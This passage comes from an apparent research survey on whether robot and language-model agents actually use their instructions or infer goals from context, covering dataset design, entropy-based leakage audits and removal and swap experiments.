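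The instruction affected behaviour more in some scenes than in others. With an empty prompt, π0.5 succeeded in 31.6% of Object trials and 5.8% of Goal trials, compared with over 90% on both with the correct prompt. GR00T N1.5, another VLA, succeeded in 70.0% of Object trials and no Goal trials with an empty prompt. When the prompt named the wrong object, GR00T still completed the original task in half of the Object trials and none of the Goal trials. Grant and colleagues conclude that the models use language mainly when they cannot determine the task from the scene alone. In a small test of 30 trials, π0.5 did the task 96.7% of the time when told not to.

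SmolVLA, the smallest model, was an exception. On Object, it succeeded in 89.2% of trials with the correct prompt and in none of 500 with an empty one, although the scene was enough to identify the task. It also failed all 12 trials with an irrelevant prompt. The model may have been relying on the instruction, or the unfamiliar text may have disrupted it. A different version of SmolVLA, trained on the MetaWorld benchmark, succeeded in 82.0% of trials on easy tasks with an empty prompt, against 85.0% with the correct one. The architecture alone therefore does not make the model rely on its instruction.

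Even for a single model, the figures vary with the details of the test. Without an instruction, π0.5 scored 31.6% on Object in Grant and colleagues' test and 56.6% in Fang and colleagues' earlier one. Part of the reason may be that Grant and colleagues started all 50 trials of each task from the same initial state. The contrast between Goal and the other suites is large enough to hold despite such differences.

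### Generating alternative instructions

The obvious repair is to give more scenes several instructions. Glossop and colleagues tried to do this without recording anything new. Their method, CAST, adds alternative endings to existing recordings, using a vision-language model to propose the instructions and a simple robot policy to supply the movements. For a wheeled robot, it works as follows:

1. A program cuts each recording into short stretches and gives each one a simple command, such as "turn left" or "go forward", based on how the robot moved.
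2. The researchers train an "atomic policy" on these stretches. Given an image and a simple command, it produces the next eight steps of movement.
3. At the boundaries between stretches, the vision-language model receives the image and the original instruction. It proposes other instructions that the robot could have followed from that point, each with a matching simple command. If the robot turned right into a hallway, an alternative might be to go to the door on the left, with the command "turn left".
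4. The atomic policy produces the movement for each new command, and the program attaches it to the recording as an alternative ending.
5. The researchers train a VLA on the original and alternative endings together.

The method depends on the atomic policy following its commands, even though it is trained on the same recordings from which other policies learn to ignore language. It can follow them because the program derives each command from the movement itself, so "turn left" always accompanies a left turn, whatever the camera shows.

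Glossop and colleagues derive a lower bound on I(A;G|C), which shows how much information such alternatives can add. Suppose one image comes with three equally common instructions, each with its own simple command. H(M|C) is then log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and H(M|G,C) is zero because the instruction determines the command. The instruction must therefore add at least about 1.6 bits of information about the action.

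The bound doesn't show whether the movement is right for the instruction, and many of the generated labels were wrong. Eleven people judged a sample of 440 and accepted about 60% of the descriptions of what the robot had done and 70% of the alternatives. The vision-language model was good at naming objects but often wrong about how the movement related to them. Some of the alternative endings would have led to a collision.

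Glossop and colleagues generated 86,000 alternative endings for navigation, and training on them still helped. They tested the robot on 27 instructions in a hallway, a kitchen area and a park, with five trials per instruction, and report a gain of 27 percentage points over a VLA trained without the alternatives. The results for the individual instructions add up to a larger gain of about 33 points, from 23 successes in 135 trials to 68. Most of it came from instructions such as "move along the benches", where successes rose from 2 to 27 out of 45. Successes on instructions about position relative to an object rose only from 14 to 17.

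The gain on a robot arm depended on whether the scene was ambiguous. Glossop and colleagues generated 500,000 alternatives for the 60,000 recordings in BridgeData V2, then tested six tasks with ten trials each. When only the relevant objects were present, the robot succeeded 35 times with the alternatives in its training data and 32 times without them. When they added distracting objects, the figures were 32 and 19. (The paper gives a total of 35 instead of 32 for the tests with distractors, but its results for the six tasks add up to 32.)

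This is what one would expect if the extra data mainly taught the robot to use its instruction, since better general handling of objects would have helped in both kinds of scene. But the gain was uneven: the robot put a mushroom in a pot in 8 of 10 trials, up from none, while its success at putting the mushroom on a plate fell from 8 to 4. The earlier model may have tended to put the mushroom on the plate regardless of the instruction, in which case its 8 successes were no evidence that it followed the instruction.

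### Recording new tasks in the same layout

Hou and Zhao added complete demonstrations instead of short endings. They chose 16 of their 59 new tasks and used scripted controllers to collect about 150 demonstrations of each, then fine-tuned π0.5 on different mixtures. The table shows the success rates on the new tasks included in training.

| Tasks in training | Demonstrations | Success before | Success after |
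|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new | 56 | 3.75% | 90% |
| 5 new and 1 official | 300 | 0% | 28% |
| 5 new and 40 official | about 2,000 | 0% | 4% |
| 16 new | about 2,400 | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| 16 new and 40 official | 4,093 | 26.2% | 27.5% |

The 90% score on a single new task shows that the model could perform the movements, but it is no evidence of instruction-following. The training data contained one scene and one instruction, so the robot could reach that score by replacing one memorised routine with another. Hou and Zhao also attribute the score to memorisation.

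The experiment with five new tasks and one official task is a better test of decorrelation. Success rose from 0% to 28% (14 of 50 trials). The robot did best when the instruction distinguished similar objects by position (60%), and worse with a new destination (10–40%) or a new type of object (10–20%).

Success barely changed across all 59 new tasks, including the 43 without training data. The model trained on 45 tasks succeeded in 22.8% of trials and the one trained on 56 tasks in 20.4%, compared with 21.4% for the original π0.5. On the official tasks, success fell from 93.8% to 89.5% for the first model and 85.5% for the second.

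### Why the gain shrank

Hou and Zhao attribute the drop from 28% to 4% to dilution, because the official recordings outnumbered the new ones. In their account, some of the 16 new tasks resembled official ones, so the original model could already do them about a quarter of the time by matching familiar patterns. Training without the official tasks destroyed this ability, and success fell to 6.2%. More generally, they argue that current VLAs lack the capacity to learn many varied instructions.

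The goal was still uncertain in the layouts with new tasks. If the roughly 2,000 recordings were spread evenly over the 45 tasks, each new task had about as many as the official task in the same layout. The dilution occurred because these layouts made up a small part of the data, and in most of the other scenes the robot could do well without its instruction. Improving on the few scenes where the instruction mattered would have reduced the average loss only slightly, much as rare distinguishing levels had little effect on average reward in the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues.

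Each task also got less training as the mixtures grew. Hou and Zhao used 200,000 training steps for every mixture except the single task. The five new tasks got about five-sixths of that training in the six-task mixture, but probably about an eighth in the 45-task mixture. A model trained for longer, or on a mixture that gave the new tasks more weight, might have done better. Hou and Zhao suggest balancing the data and starting with the tasks that most need language.

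Their experiment is therefore weak evidence for a basic limit on what VLAs can learn. They updated only a small set of added weights, a common way to save memory. The table's success rates for the larger mixtures also come from only 50 to 80 trials each, though the tests on all 59 new tasks were larger, with 20 trials per task. LIBERO's own Goal suite contradicts the strongest version of their claim, since several VLAs learned its ten tasks in one scene with over 95% success. No model in these studies has been shown to learn many instructions in many scenes and then follow new instructions reliably.

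### What another instruction costs

For each additional instruction, someone has to check that it is feasible in the scene, obtain the correct movements and decide what counts as success. Simulation reduces this work. Hou and Zhao could script their demonstrations and let the simulator detect success, but they still collected data for only 16 of their 59 new tasks. With real robots, people have to do much of the work. Glossop and colleagues needed fewer new recordings, but their navigation tests alone took 21 hours, partly because people had to judge behaviour that no program could score, such as moving along a wall.

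A new instruction may need few demonstrations if the robot already has the skill. Fang and colleagues tested this on their real robot by varying the number of demonstrations for four alternative tasks, while keeping 20 demonstrations of the main task in each scene. With no demonstrations of the alternatives, the robot succeeded in 3 of 40 trials. With one demonstration of each, it succeeded in 8, and with two, in 22. Each scene had two alternatives, so with two demonstrations of each, they made up 4 of the scene's 24 recordings. Ten trials per task is a small sample, and success on one of the four tasks fell slightly between one demonstration and two, but the overall rise is large.

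The number of possible instructions grows much faster than the number of objects. A table with five movable objects and four places to put them allows 20 simple instructions, and choosing two different ones in order gives 380 two-step tasks. Recording two demonstrations of each task would take 760 recordings for one table. The robot that added an unwanted banana shows that order and stopping points need training too. A robot that understood the parts of an instruction would not need demonstrations of every combination, but π0.5's failure with new destinations suggests that current training does not reliably produce this understanding.

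Lian and colleagues regard collecting ambiguous scenes as the fundamental long-term solution. They also change the training objective, because re-recording or relabelling existing data on a large scale is expensive and shortcuts can survive in broader datasets wherever the scene still predicts the task. Fang and colleagues add that nobody can anticipate every task a user may need, because new objects and goals keep appearing once the robot is in use.

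## What changes when the goal is free text and the context is unbounded?

Software removes some of the costs that limit robotics. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to create 1,000 simulated applications, such as online shops and travel sites, with ten tasks each. Each application cost about 57 cents to generate, including its database, the tools for operating it and the code for checking each task. At that price, a designer can write many instructions for one environment.

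The harder problem is that a language agent's context often reveals what the user wants. A bowl and a stove on a table are compatible with many instructions, but a failing test in a repository strongly suggests that the user wants the agent to make the test pass. Clues come from the agent's own earlier steps, general knowledge of what people want, the way designers build training sets, and files that exist because of the goal.

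### Files that exist because of the goal

Someone who asks an agent to fix a bug usually has a program that doesn't work. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) used this to produce training data by introducing small bugs into 128 Python repositories and keeping each bug that made at least one passing test fail. This gave 50,137 repair tasks. If the failing tests are still in the repository, an agent can run them and find out what to fix without reading the user's description.

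Yang and colleagues compared several kinds of problem description on 600 of their tasks. A strong model made 319 successful repairs with the original description and 259 with a fixed template. The repository may therefore have supplied much of the necessary information, although a template can also hint at where the bug is. The model made 390 successful repairs when given the code and output of a failing test.

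The failing test also changed what a smaller model learned from recordings of these repairs. On 500 new tasks, this model tried to reproduce the bug in only 127 runs, compared with 379 for a model trained with ordinary descriptions. Yang and colleagues attribute its lower success rate (7.3% against 7.7%) to these fewer attempts, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

Some developers hide the most direct clues. Qwen (2026), the Alibaba team behind the Qwen models, generated about 800,000 software tasks and left out the test files that trigger the bugs to reduce shortcut learning. *SWE-Next* (2026) similarly omits the tests that a repair has to pass from the agent's prompt by default. The bug remains in both cases, and an agent may still find it by using the program.

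Breakage gives designers a task and a way to check the result. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes CLI-Gym, in which agents deliberately break command-line environments to create repair tasks. Databases can also contain clues to the task. In Agent World Model, the language model writes the tasks first and then creates the records they require. For example, a task to refund a damaged lamp requires an order for a lamp. However, ten tasks share each database, so its records point to ten goals.

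### The agent's own earlier steps

As with the gridworld agent on its way to the key, a language agent's history can reveal its goal even when the starting state does not. Suppose an agent on a travel site must find either the cheapest flight or the fastest one, and the two goals are equally likely. The starting page is the same for both, so H(G|C) is 1 bit. Each step in the demonstrations is nine times as likely under one goal as under the other. For example, the demonstrator sorts by price in 90% of episodes when looking for the cheapest flight and in 10% when looking for the fastest.

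Each step multiplies the odds by nine. After two steps that both fit the cheapest flight, the odds are 81 to 1, so the probability of that goal is 81/82, or about 98.8%. The remaining uncertainty is

(81/82) × log₂(82/81) + (1/82) × log₂ 82 ≈ 0.02 + 0.08 ≈ 0.10 bits

Steps do not always agree. Suppose that each step independently has a 90% chance of pointing to the true goal and a 10% chance of pointing to the other goal. In 18% of two-step histories, the steps point to different goals and the uncertainty is back to 1 bit. H(G|C) averages over all histories, so it falls more slowly than the uncertainty in a history whose steps all agree.

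| Steps taken | Uncertainty if all steps agree | Average over all histories, H(G\|C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 2 | 0.10 bits | 0.26 bits |
| 3 | 0.02 bits | 0.14 bits |
| 4 | 0.002 bits | 0.08 bits |

Real steps are rarely independent. After sorting by price, an agent will probably click the first result whatever its goal, so the click adds little evidence about the goal. And when a competent demonstrator works towards a goal, most of a long episode takes place after the goal has become fairly obvious, however well the designer decorrelated the starting state. In Agent World Model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet took an average of 8.5 steps per task.

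In a demonstration, the history is good evidence about the goal because the demonstrator knew the goal. In use, the agent produces the history itself. If an agent that infers its goal from earlier steps sorts by duration by mistake, it now has 9-to-1 evidence for the wrong flight. Liu and colleagues describe a case where Qwen3.5-Plus had no usable task description, but its history showed it had selected grey on a page selling curtains. The model reasoned that grey was probably a requirement, since there would otherwise have been no reason to click on it, and bought the curtains.

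*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this kind of error with a model that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light predicts the driver's braking, the model learns to treat it as a cause of braking rather than an effect, and brakes only when the light is already on.

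De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared policies with and without access to the car's past positions. The policy with this history better predicted the expert's actions in recordings it had not seen. When it drove the car itself, it covered about half the distance that the other policy did and had almost twice as many collisions. A policy with low error on held-out demonstrations can therefore still rely on a shortcut, because the shortcut works in those demonstrations too.

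Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, studied imitators that simply repeat the previous action. For example, if a recording shows a car waiting at a red light and driving off when the light turns green, a policy that copies the last action is right at every moment except when the driver switches from the brake to the accelerator. If that policy drives the car itself, the car never moves. Wen and colleagues hypothesise that this problem arises when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the imitator can easily recover past actions from what it sees.

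One way to test for copying is to train a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. In a test on six simulated robot tasks, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's in every task. For a simulated humanoid, the prediction error was 0.018 for the imitator and 0.69 for the expert.

Language agents easily meet the second condition, since their past actions are usually written out in the prompt. There is also weak evidence of copying in the results of Yang and colleagues. More than a quarter of their trained model's attempts contained a run of at least ten repeated commands, compared with under 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had produced the demonstrations. But the smaller model may simply have got stuck more often.

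A language agent can also copy at a higher level, by continuing the plan that its history suggests without repeating any single action. Deleting the history would prevent this, but the agent needs it to know what it has already done. Wen and colleagues similarly argue that in driving, it would be very hard for an imitator to predict the next action without any information about the previous one.

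### What people usually want

Some clues contain no information about the particular user. In Agent World Model, before any database exists, the language model receives only a short description of a setting, such as "an online shopping platform", and writes ten things that users are likely to want there. The model relies on what it learned in pretraining about how people use such sites, and an agent built on a similar model would start with much the same expectations.

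*SWEeper-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can find bugs, which depends on this kind of knowledge. In one task, the agent is asked to find and fix issues in the "board sharing and membership" part of Focalboard, a project-management application, without being told what is broken. It has to use the application and notice behaviour that a user would not want, so it needs some idea of how sharing a board normally works.

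The model starts training with these expectations even if a designer rebalances the training data. The designer can make unusual requests as common as ordinary ones, so that H(G|C) is high in the data, but the model will still initially assign more probability to the ordinary request, and training has to overcome this.

Expectations can also enter the data through the language model that writes the tasks. A request that one model is likely to write is probably easy for a similar model to predict. In *Fara-1.5* (2026), a project to train agents that use a computer, the model that writes the tasks also receives a few human-written examples and a description of an imagined user. Different users could want different things from the same calendar or inbox, so this may make the tasks less predictable.

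### How designers build agent training sets

Many training sets pair each starting state with a single task, even when they appear to reuse environments. *AgentMercury* (2026), for example, contains about ten tasks per simulated company (43,300 tasks in 4,326 companies), but each task changes the company's initial data, so the agent does not see one state with ten different instructions.

| Training set | Tasks and environments | Tasks per starting state | How the tasks were written |
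|---|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model (Wang and colleagues) | 10,000 tasks in 1,000 applications | 10 | A language model wrote them from a description of the setting, before the application existed |
| SWE-smith (Yang and colleagues) | 50,137 tasks in 128 repositories | Usually 1, because each task has its own bug | A language model wrote them from the bug, a failing test and the test output |
| *AgentMercury* | 43,300 tasks in 4,326 companies | Usually 1, because each task changes the initial data | A generator combined a company with an imagined user and an objective |

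Agent World Model comes closest to LIBERO's Goal suite, which has one scene with ten instructions. If the ten tasks are equally common, the goal carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information when the agent starts. Different tasks can also start from the same data on Fara-1.5's six synthetic websites, because a program resets the database between attempts.

SWE-smith shares environments mainly to save storage. The older benchmark SWE-bench has a separate software image for each task, and Yang and colleagues estimate that 50,000 tasks built that way would need 50 to 150 terabytes. SWE-smith uses one image per repository and needed 295 gigabytes. An average repository has 381 tasks, and the data-analysis library pandas has 2,277.

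Before the agent has opened a file, all the tasks in a repository look nearly the same. Identifying one of 381 equally common tasks takes about 8.6 bits of information, which the agent has to get from the description or the code. If the failing tests are visible, one test command can remove almost all of this uncertainty. In this dataset, a broken program also always means that the user wants a repair. The user never asks the agent to explain the bug without changing the code, or to work on the documentation and ignore the failing test.

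Benchmark results give designers little reason to add other kinds of task to the same environment. Yang and colleagues trained models on 700 recordings drawn from 4, 25, 50 or 100 repositories, and performance rose with the number of repositories. The average number of recordings per repository fell from 175 with 4 repositories to 7 with 100, so with the total fixed, models did better when trained on more environments with fewer tasks in each. But the benchmark too consists of bugs to fix, so it could not have shown a benefit from learning to choose among different kinds of goal.

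Some designers build the starting state around the task. In *OS-Helix* (2026), an agent explores a desktop application and its files, then proposes an instruction and a starting configuration for the task. This makes the instruction realistic and feasible, but the configuration can then contain clues to it.

Other designers start with a recording and write the instruction afterwards. In *OS-Genesis* (2024), a program tries out an application's buttons and menus, and a model then guesses what a user might have been doing. A click on a dropdown menu might become part of the task "configure application settings". In *Davinci-Tool* (2026), an agent explores a set of tools, and a language model writes tasks that the recorded calls could have accomplished. In both methods, a model then carries out the new instruction to produce the final training example.

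An instruction written after the actions are recorded can still add information beyond what the scene provides. The robot-training method CAST derived its simple commands from recorded movements, and they were informative because the movements varied within similar scenes. But an explorer tends to do the same thing whenever it reaches the same screen. The screen then predicts the recorded actions, and those actions determine the instruction, so an agent can guess the instruction from the screen. Davinci-Tool can produce several tasks from one exploration, but this helps only if the tasks require different actions from a shared starting point.

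### Where the goal input ends

All these measurements depend on separating the goal input from the context. In a gridworld, the two arrive through different channels, but a user of a language agent often puts both in one message, for example by pasting an error log under the words "please fix this".

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) contains an extreme case. Its bug-fixing tasks use a fixed message template, which asks the agent to make the code pass some new tests and then includes the changes to those tests. Only the test changes differ from task to task. The agent receives the same text whether these changes count as goal input or as context. But if they count as goal input, the goal varies widely, and if they count as context, the goal input is the same sentence every time and H(G|C) is zero.

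The same choice affects removal and swap tests. When Liu and colleagues blanked out the task, their scripts also replaced exact copies of it elsewhere in the prompt. They excluded web-shopping histories with visible search queries, because a query such as "grey blackout curtains" can repeat what the user asked for. They kept object names, completed operations and selected options. Another team could reasonably remove the selected options too, which would leave the agent with less information about its goal.

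There is no uniquely correct way to decide what counts as context, so a figure for H(G|C) is meaningful only if it comes with a statement of what was counted. Where it is unclear whether something counts, it makes sense to calculate the figure both with and without it.

### Different words for the same goal

Free text creates a second problem because people can express one goal in many ways. Suppose the designer of the gridworld with one goal per room writes each goal in eight equally common wordings. If each wording counts as a separate goal, H(G|C) rises from 0 to 3 bits, but a goal-blind policy still succeeds every time because the correct action has not changed.

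The solution is to group instructions that require the same actions. Let T be the exact text of the instruction and K the group it belongs to. Since the text and the context together determine the group, the uncertainty splits into two parts:

H(T|C) = H(K|C) + H(T|K,C)

The first part, H(K|C), is uncertainty about what to do, and the second is uncertainty about wording. If wording has no effect on the correct action within a group, the text can add at most H(K|C) bits of information about the action. In the example, all 3 bits belong to the second part. Asking a language model to rephrase every instruction therefore makes the dataset more varied but gives the agent no more reason to read its goal.

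Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, face a similar problem with the actions of language agents. An agent can word the same question, such as who the president of the United States is, in several ways, and ordinary reinforcement learning treats each wording as a separate action. They use a pretrained encoder, a model that converts text into a list of numbers, so that actions with similar meanings get similar lists.

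Similarity of meaning is only a rough guide for grouping goals. "Archive the invoices from May" and "archive the invoices from June" are very similar but require different actions. Conversely, "delete the photo" and "empty the folder" differ in meaning but require the same action if the photo is the only file in the folder. *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch, 2024) therefore proposes a method for judging whether two goal descriptions are paraphrases within a specific interface.

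The right grouping also depends on the question. Instructions can be grouped by the result they require when the question is about a complete task, but grouping them by the next action makes more sense for a single step. Searches for the cheapest flight and the fastest flight require different results, but both may begin with a click on the search button.

### How to audit a dataset by guessing the goal

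In the gridworld, a designer can calculate H(G|C) from a table of counts. This fails when nearly every context occurs only once. A context that occurs once has only one instruction in the table, so its calculated uncertainty is zero even if a different user could easily have asked for something else.

An alternative is to train a model to guess the goal from the context and measure how well it does on new examples. The guesser assigns a probability q(g|c) to each possible goal. Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(g|c) for the goals that actually occur, and it has two parts:

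cross-entropy = H(G|C) + Σ p(c) Σ p(g|c) log₂ [p(g|c) / q(g|c)]

The second term measures how far the guesser's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero for a perfect guesser and positive for any other, so the cross-entropy is an upper bound on H(G|C). For a dataset of agent recordings, the audit could work as follows:

1. The designer decides what counts as context and removes copies of the instruction from it.
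2. For each context, the designer lists several feasible goals that require different actions, including the true one. If ten tasks share an application, they can serve as the list.
3. A model learns to pick out the true goal from the context alone. The designer tests it on recordings that it has not seen.
4. The designer repeats the test with the history cut off at the start, after one step, after two steps, and so on.

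Suppose ten equally common tasks share an application, so there are about 3.3 bits of uncertainty about which task is being done. If the guesser's cross-entropy is 3.3 bits at the start and 0.8 bits after two steps, at most 0.8 bits of that uncertainty remain. The starting state and the first two steps have therefore revealed at least 2.5 bits, and from then on the instruction can add at most 0.8 bits about the next action.

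The first figure is harder to interpret, because the starting state may reveal nothing or the guesser may have missed the clues. This kind of audit can prove that a context leaks the goal, but it can't rule out a leak. Berkovitch gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro recorded actions on Android devices and websites and asked them to identify the user's goal. Both did worse than people, so a designer who relied on either model would have underestimated how much the recordings revealed. Newer models may well do better. The guesser should be at least as capable as the agent in training, or the agent could find clues that the guesser missed.

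An audit may again miss part of the leakage if it tests the guesser only on new repositories. A guesser that has seen other recordings from the same repository can learn which tasks tend to occur there, but in a new repository it can use only general clues, such as the link between failing tests and repairs. An agent in training can exploit both kinds of information.

Instead of choosing from a list of goals, the guesser can predict the instruction word by word. Its score is still an upper bound on the uncertainty about what to do, but usually a loose one, because it also includes uncertainty about the wording. A score of 20 bits could mean that the goal is hard to guess, or that the goal is obvious but could be phrased in many ways.

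The results can also guide the collection of new data. A designer can look for contexts where the guesser is nearly certain and write new instructions for them that call for different actions. In a repository with a failing test, one instruction might be to explain the failure without changing any code. In a half-finished flight search, the user might say they have decided to take the train.

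## Do language-model agents act on the context instead of the instruction?

Language-model agents usually follow an instruction that conflicts with their context, but this behavior is easily disrupted. When the instruction is missing, they often do what the context suggests. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of tasks makes them more likely to repeat familiar actions after the task has changed, and even capable models can depart from their instructions after a long history of pursuing a different goal.

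A dataset audit can show that the context contains clues to the goal, but not whether agents rely on them. Researchers had related doubts about language models before agents were common. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) asked models whether one sentence followed from another. The models learned the task from a few examples just as quickly when an irrelevant remark about soup stock replaced the question. Only T0++, which had the broadest instruction training, distinguished between all the kinds of prompt, and it did so only when given no examples.

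Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, removed the meaning from task descriptions before training and left at most a list of possible answers. Models trained this way did almost as well as models trained on the full descriptions. With little training data, instruction-tuned models reached 43% accuracy on classification tasks, while random guessing among the valid answers reached 42.6%, so most of the apparent gain came from learning the answer format. Alpaca, which was trained on 52,000 varied instructions, depended more on the description. Its score on open-ended tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8 without one.

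### Agents with no task description

An agent has more information than these models did, because it also sees the results of its earlier steps. Liu and colleagues ran their removal test on 400 states from the middle of unfinished tasks: 150 from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores; 150 from ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments; and 100 from WebShop, a simulated online shop. Five models each responded ten times to every state, with the task blanked out and the option to ask the user a question.

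| Model | Acted in ALFWorld | Acted in ScienceWorld | Acted in WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |

Of the 20,000 responses, 83% were ordinary actions and 15% were requests for information about the task. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash asked far more often in ScienceWorld than elsewhere. This may be partly because asking is easier there. ScienceWorld has its own command for displaying the task, and more than 90% of requests there used it.

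The rates also depend on the prompt. In the main experiment, the models wrote some analysis before responding. When Liu and colleagues asked for only the final choice, GPT-5.6 Sol's requests for information in ALFWorld rose from 18.7% to 27.3% of responses, while Qwen3.5-Plus's fell from 10.7% to 2.5%.

Some models kept acting even when they recognized that the task was missing or unclear. In WebShop, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's analysis acknowledged this for 920 of its 960 actions. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely acknowledged it, but it returned a median of only 106 characters of analysis, compared with about 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so the lack of acknowledgment is weak evidence that it failed to recognize the problem.

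### States that suggest a next step

The averages combine states where the history suggests a particular next step with states where it leaves several steps equally plausible. An agent that has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe will naturally open the safe, but one that has picked up the phone and gone nowhere could still take it to many places. Liu and colleagues wrote rules to separate the two kinds of state, using only what the agent could see, and set aside states that fitted neither description. In WebShop, they classified a state as suggesting a purchase once the agent had chosen a value for every option on the product page.

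The table shows how often each model acted in states that suggest a next step, followed by how often it acted in states that leave a choice open.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.7% / 28.9% | 60.2% / 1.8% | 100% / 89.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 93.7% / 14.3% | 58.4% / 13.9% | 99.8% / 92.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.3% / 58.3% | 95.8% / 87.5% | 98.0% / 87.2% |
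| Qwen3-32B | 96.3% / 76.9% | 97.2% / 87.5% | 99.2% / 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.5% / 95.4% | 95.8% / 92.1% | 96.4% / 87.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's overall figure for ALFWorld therefore depends heavily on which states were selected. Of the 150 states, 104 suggested a next step and only 35 left a choice open. If the two kinds had been equally common, the model would have acted in about 64% of responses instead of 81%.

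Some actions make sense under almost any goal, like moving forward in the gridworld corridor. Opening the safe makes sense under most goals that would have brought an agent there with a phone. Liu and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4, judge whether each action depended on the missing details, and they report the results for responses that acknowledged details were missing. GPT-5.6 Sol produced few such responses. For the other four models, 48–90% of actions depended on the missing details in ALFWorld, 38–61% in ScienceWorld and at least 99% in WebShop. Many actions in the two text simulations, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, therefore did not commit the agent to a guess about its goal.

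Continuing is harder to justify in WebShop, where GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 89% of responses even when an option still had to be chosen and it did not know what the user wanted to buy. The WebShop prompt may have encouraged this, because it includes a step limit and guidelines about when to stop browsing.

### Unclear instructions over a whole episode

Liu and colleagues also ran complete episodes in which they damaged the instruction instead of deleting it. In ALFWorld, "put a kettle in the shelf" became "kettle shelf". In ScienceWorld, they removed details such as which result belonged in which box, and in WebShop they added conflicting requirements, such as two different sizes for one rug. Agents could ask for clarification and received the full original task if their question was relevant, but they asked no questions in 82% of the 2,250 episodes.

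The drop in success depended on what the instruction left out. GPT-5.6 Sol never asked a question in ALFWorld and still succeeded in 90.0% of episodes, compared with 94.7% with the full instruction, so its guess about the kettle was usually right. In ScienceWorld, its success rate fell from 84.0% to 52.0%. It asked no question in 59 of the 62 episodes that it completed with the full instruction but failed with the damaged one. In some of these, it picked a box without knowing the sorting rule. Whether an agent should ask in such cases depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do.

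The results for Qwen3-8B suggest that history makes a model less likely to ask. In ALFWorld episodes that started from the beginning with damaged instructions, it asked at least once in 44% of episodes. In states taken from the middle of a task, it asked in only about 1% of responses, even though it had no instruction at all. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a whole episode offers many chances to ask, but the gap is very large.

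### Training and the swap test

To find out whether agents ignore an instruction that is present, Liu and colleagues ran a swap test during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce recorded responses. They trained seven open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, separately in each environment, for 800 steps on about 1,500 examples.

The test used 458 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the recorded action suited the original task but was wrong for the replacement. The table shows how often the models took that action when given the replacement task, before training and after 800 steps.

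| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.4% → 21.1% | 0.5% → 10.2% | 10.0% → 8.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% → 14.3% | 0.6% → 6.6% | 7.4% → 12.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.1% → 15.3% | 0.5% → 7.8% | 6.2% → 7.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% → 18.9% | 1.0% → 9.1% | 6.3% → 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6% → 42.9% | 0.0% → 16.3% | 0.1% → 19.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2% → 37.9% | 0.2% → 13.3% | 2.3% → 17.9% |
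| Ministral-8B | 6.0% → 55.0% | 2.2% → 33.1% | 4.9% → 22.9% |

The rate rose in 20 of the 21 cases. A larger model did not clearly lower the rate, since Qwen3-32B ended with a higher rate than Qwen3-8B in every environment.

In an earlier version of the study, for example, an agent trained to heat food sometimes went to the microwave when told to cool it. The same model answered correctly when asked directly whether a microwave should be used for cooling, so it had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it.

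The low starting rates may exaggerate the effect of training. An untrained model may rarely choose the recorded action under any task, and a response in an unusable format counts as not repeating it. But the models had probably learned the format within the first few steps, and most of the rise in ALFWorld came later, from between 2% and 14% after 20 steps to between 14% and 55% after 800.

Most of the trained models still avoided the old action most of the time. A goal-blind agent would choose the old action equally often under both tasks, so how often a model chooses it under the replacement task alone does not show how close the model is to being goal-blind. Avoiding the old action also does not mean that the agent chose a good one.

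The replacement goals were also absent from the training data, so some errors may resemble those of the robots that followed ten practised instructions but failed on new ones. The agent may read its instruction but fall back on a familiar action because it doesn't know how to carry the instruction out.

### Mixing environments and restating the task

Training Qwen3-8B on all three environments together, instead of one at a time, roughly halved the rate at which it repeated the old action in ALFWorld but made almost no difference in ScienceWorld or WebShop. Liu and colleagues ran this mixed training for 2,400 steps, or about 800 per environment. The rate still rose from 0.6% to 7.2% in ALFWorld, from 0.6% to 5.9% in ScienceWorld and from 7.4% to 11.4% in WebShop.

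The result provides little evidence about scene decorrelation. Combining three datasets gives the model more contexts, but doesn't pair any one context with more goals, so the data give the agent no new reason to read its instruction in a familiar context.

Besides avoiding the old action, an agent had to choose a correct one for the replacement task. Liu and colleagues had verified one correct next action for each replacement task, and the model trained on the mixture chose it in 13.3% of responses in ALFWorld, 24.6% in ScienceWorld and 77.8% in WebShop. Other actions could also have been correct, so the true success rates may be higher.

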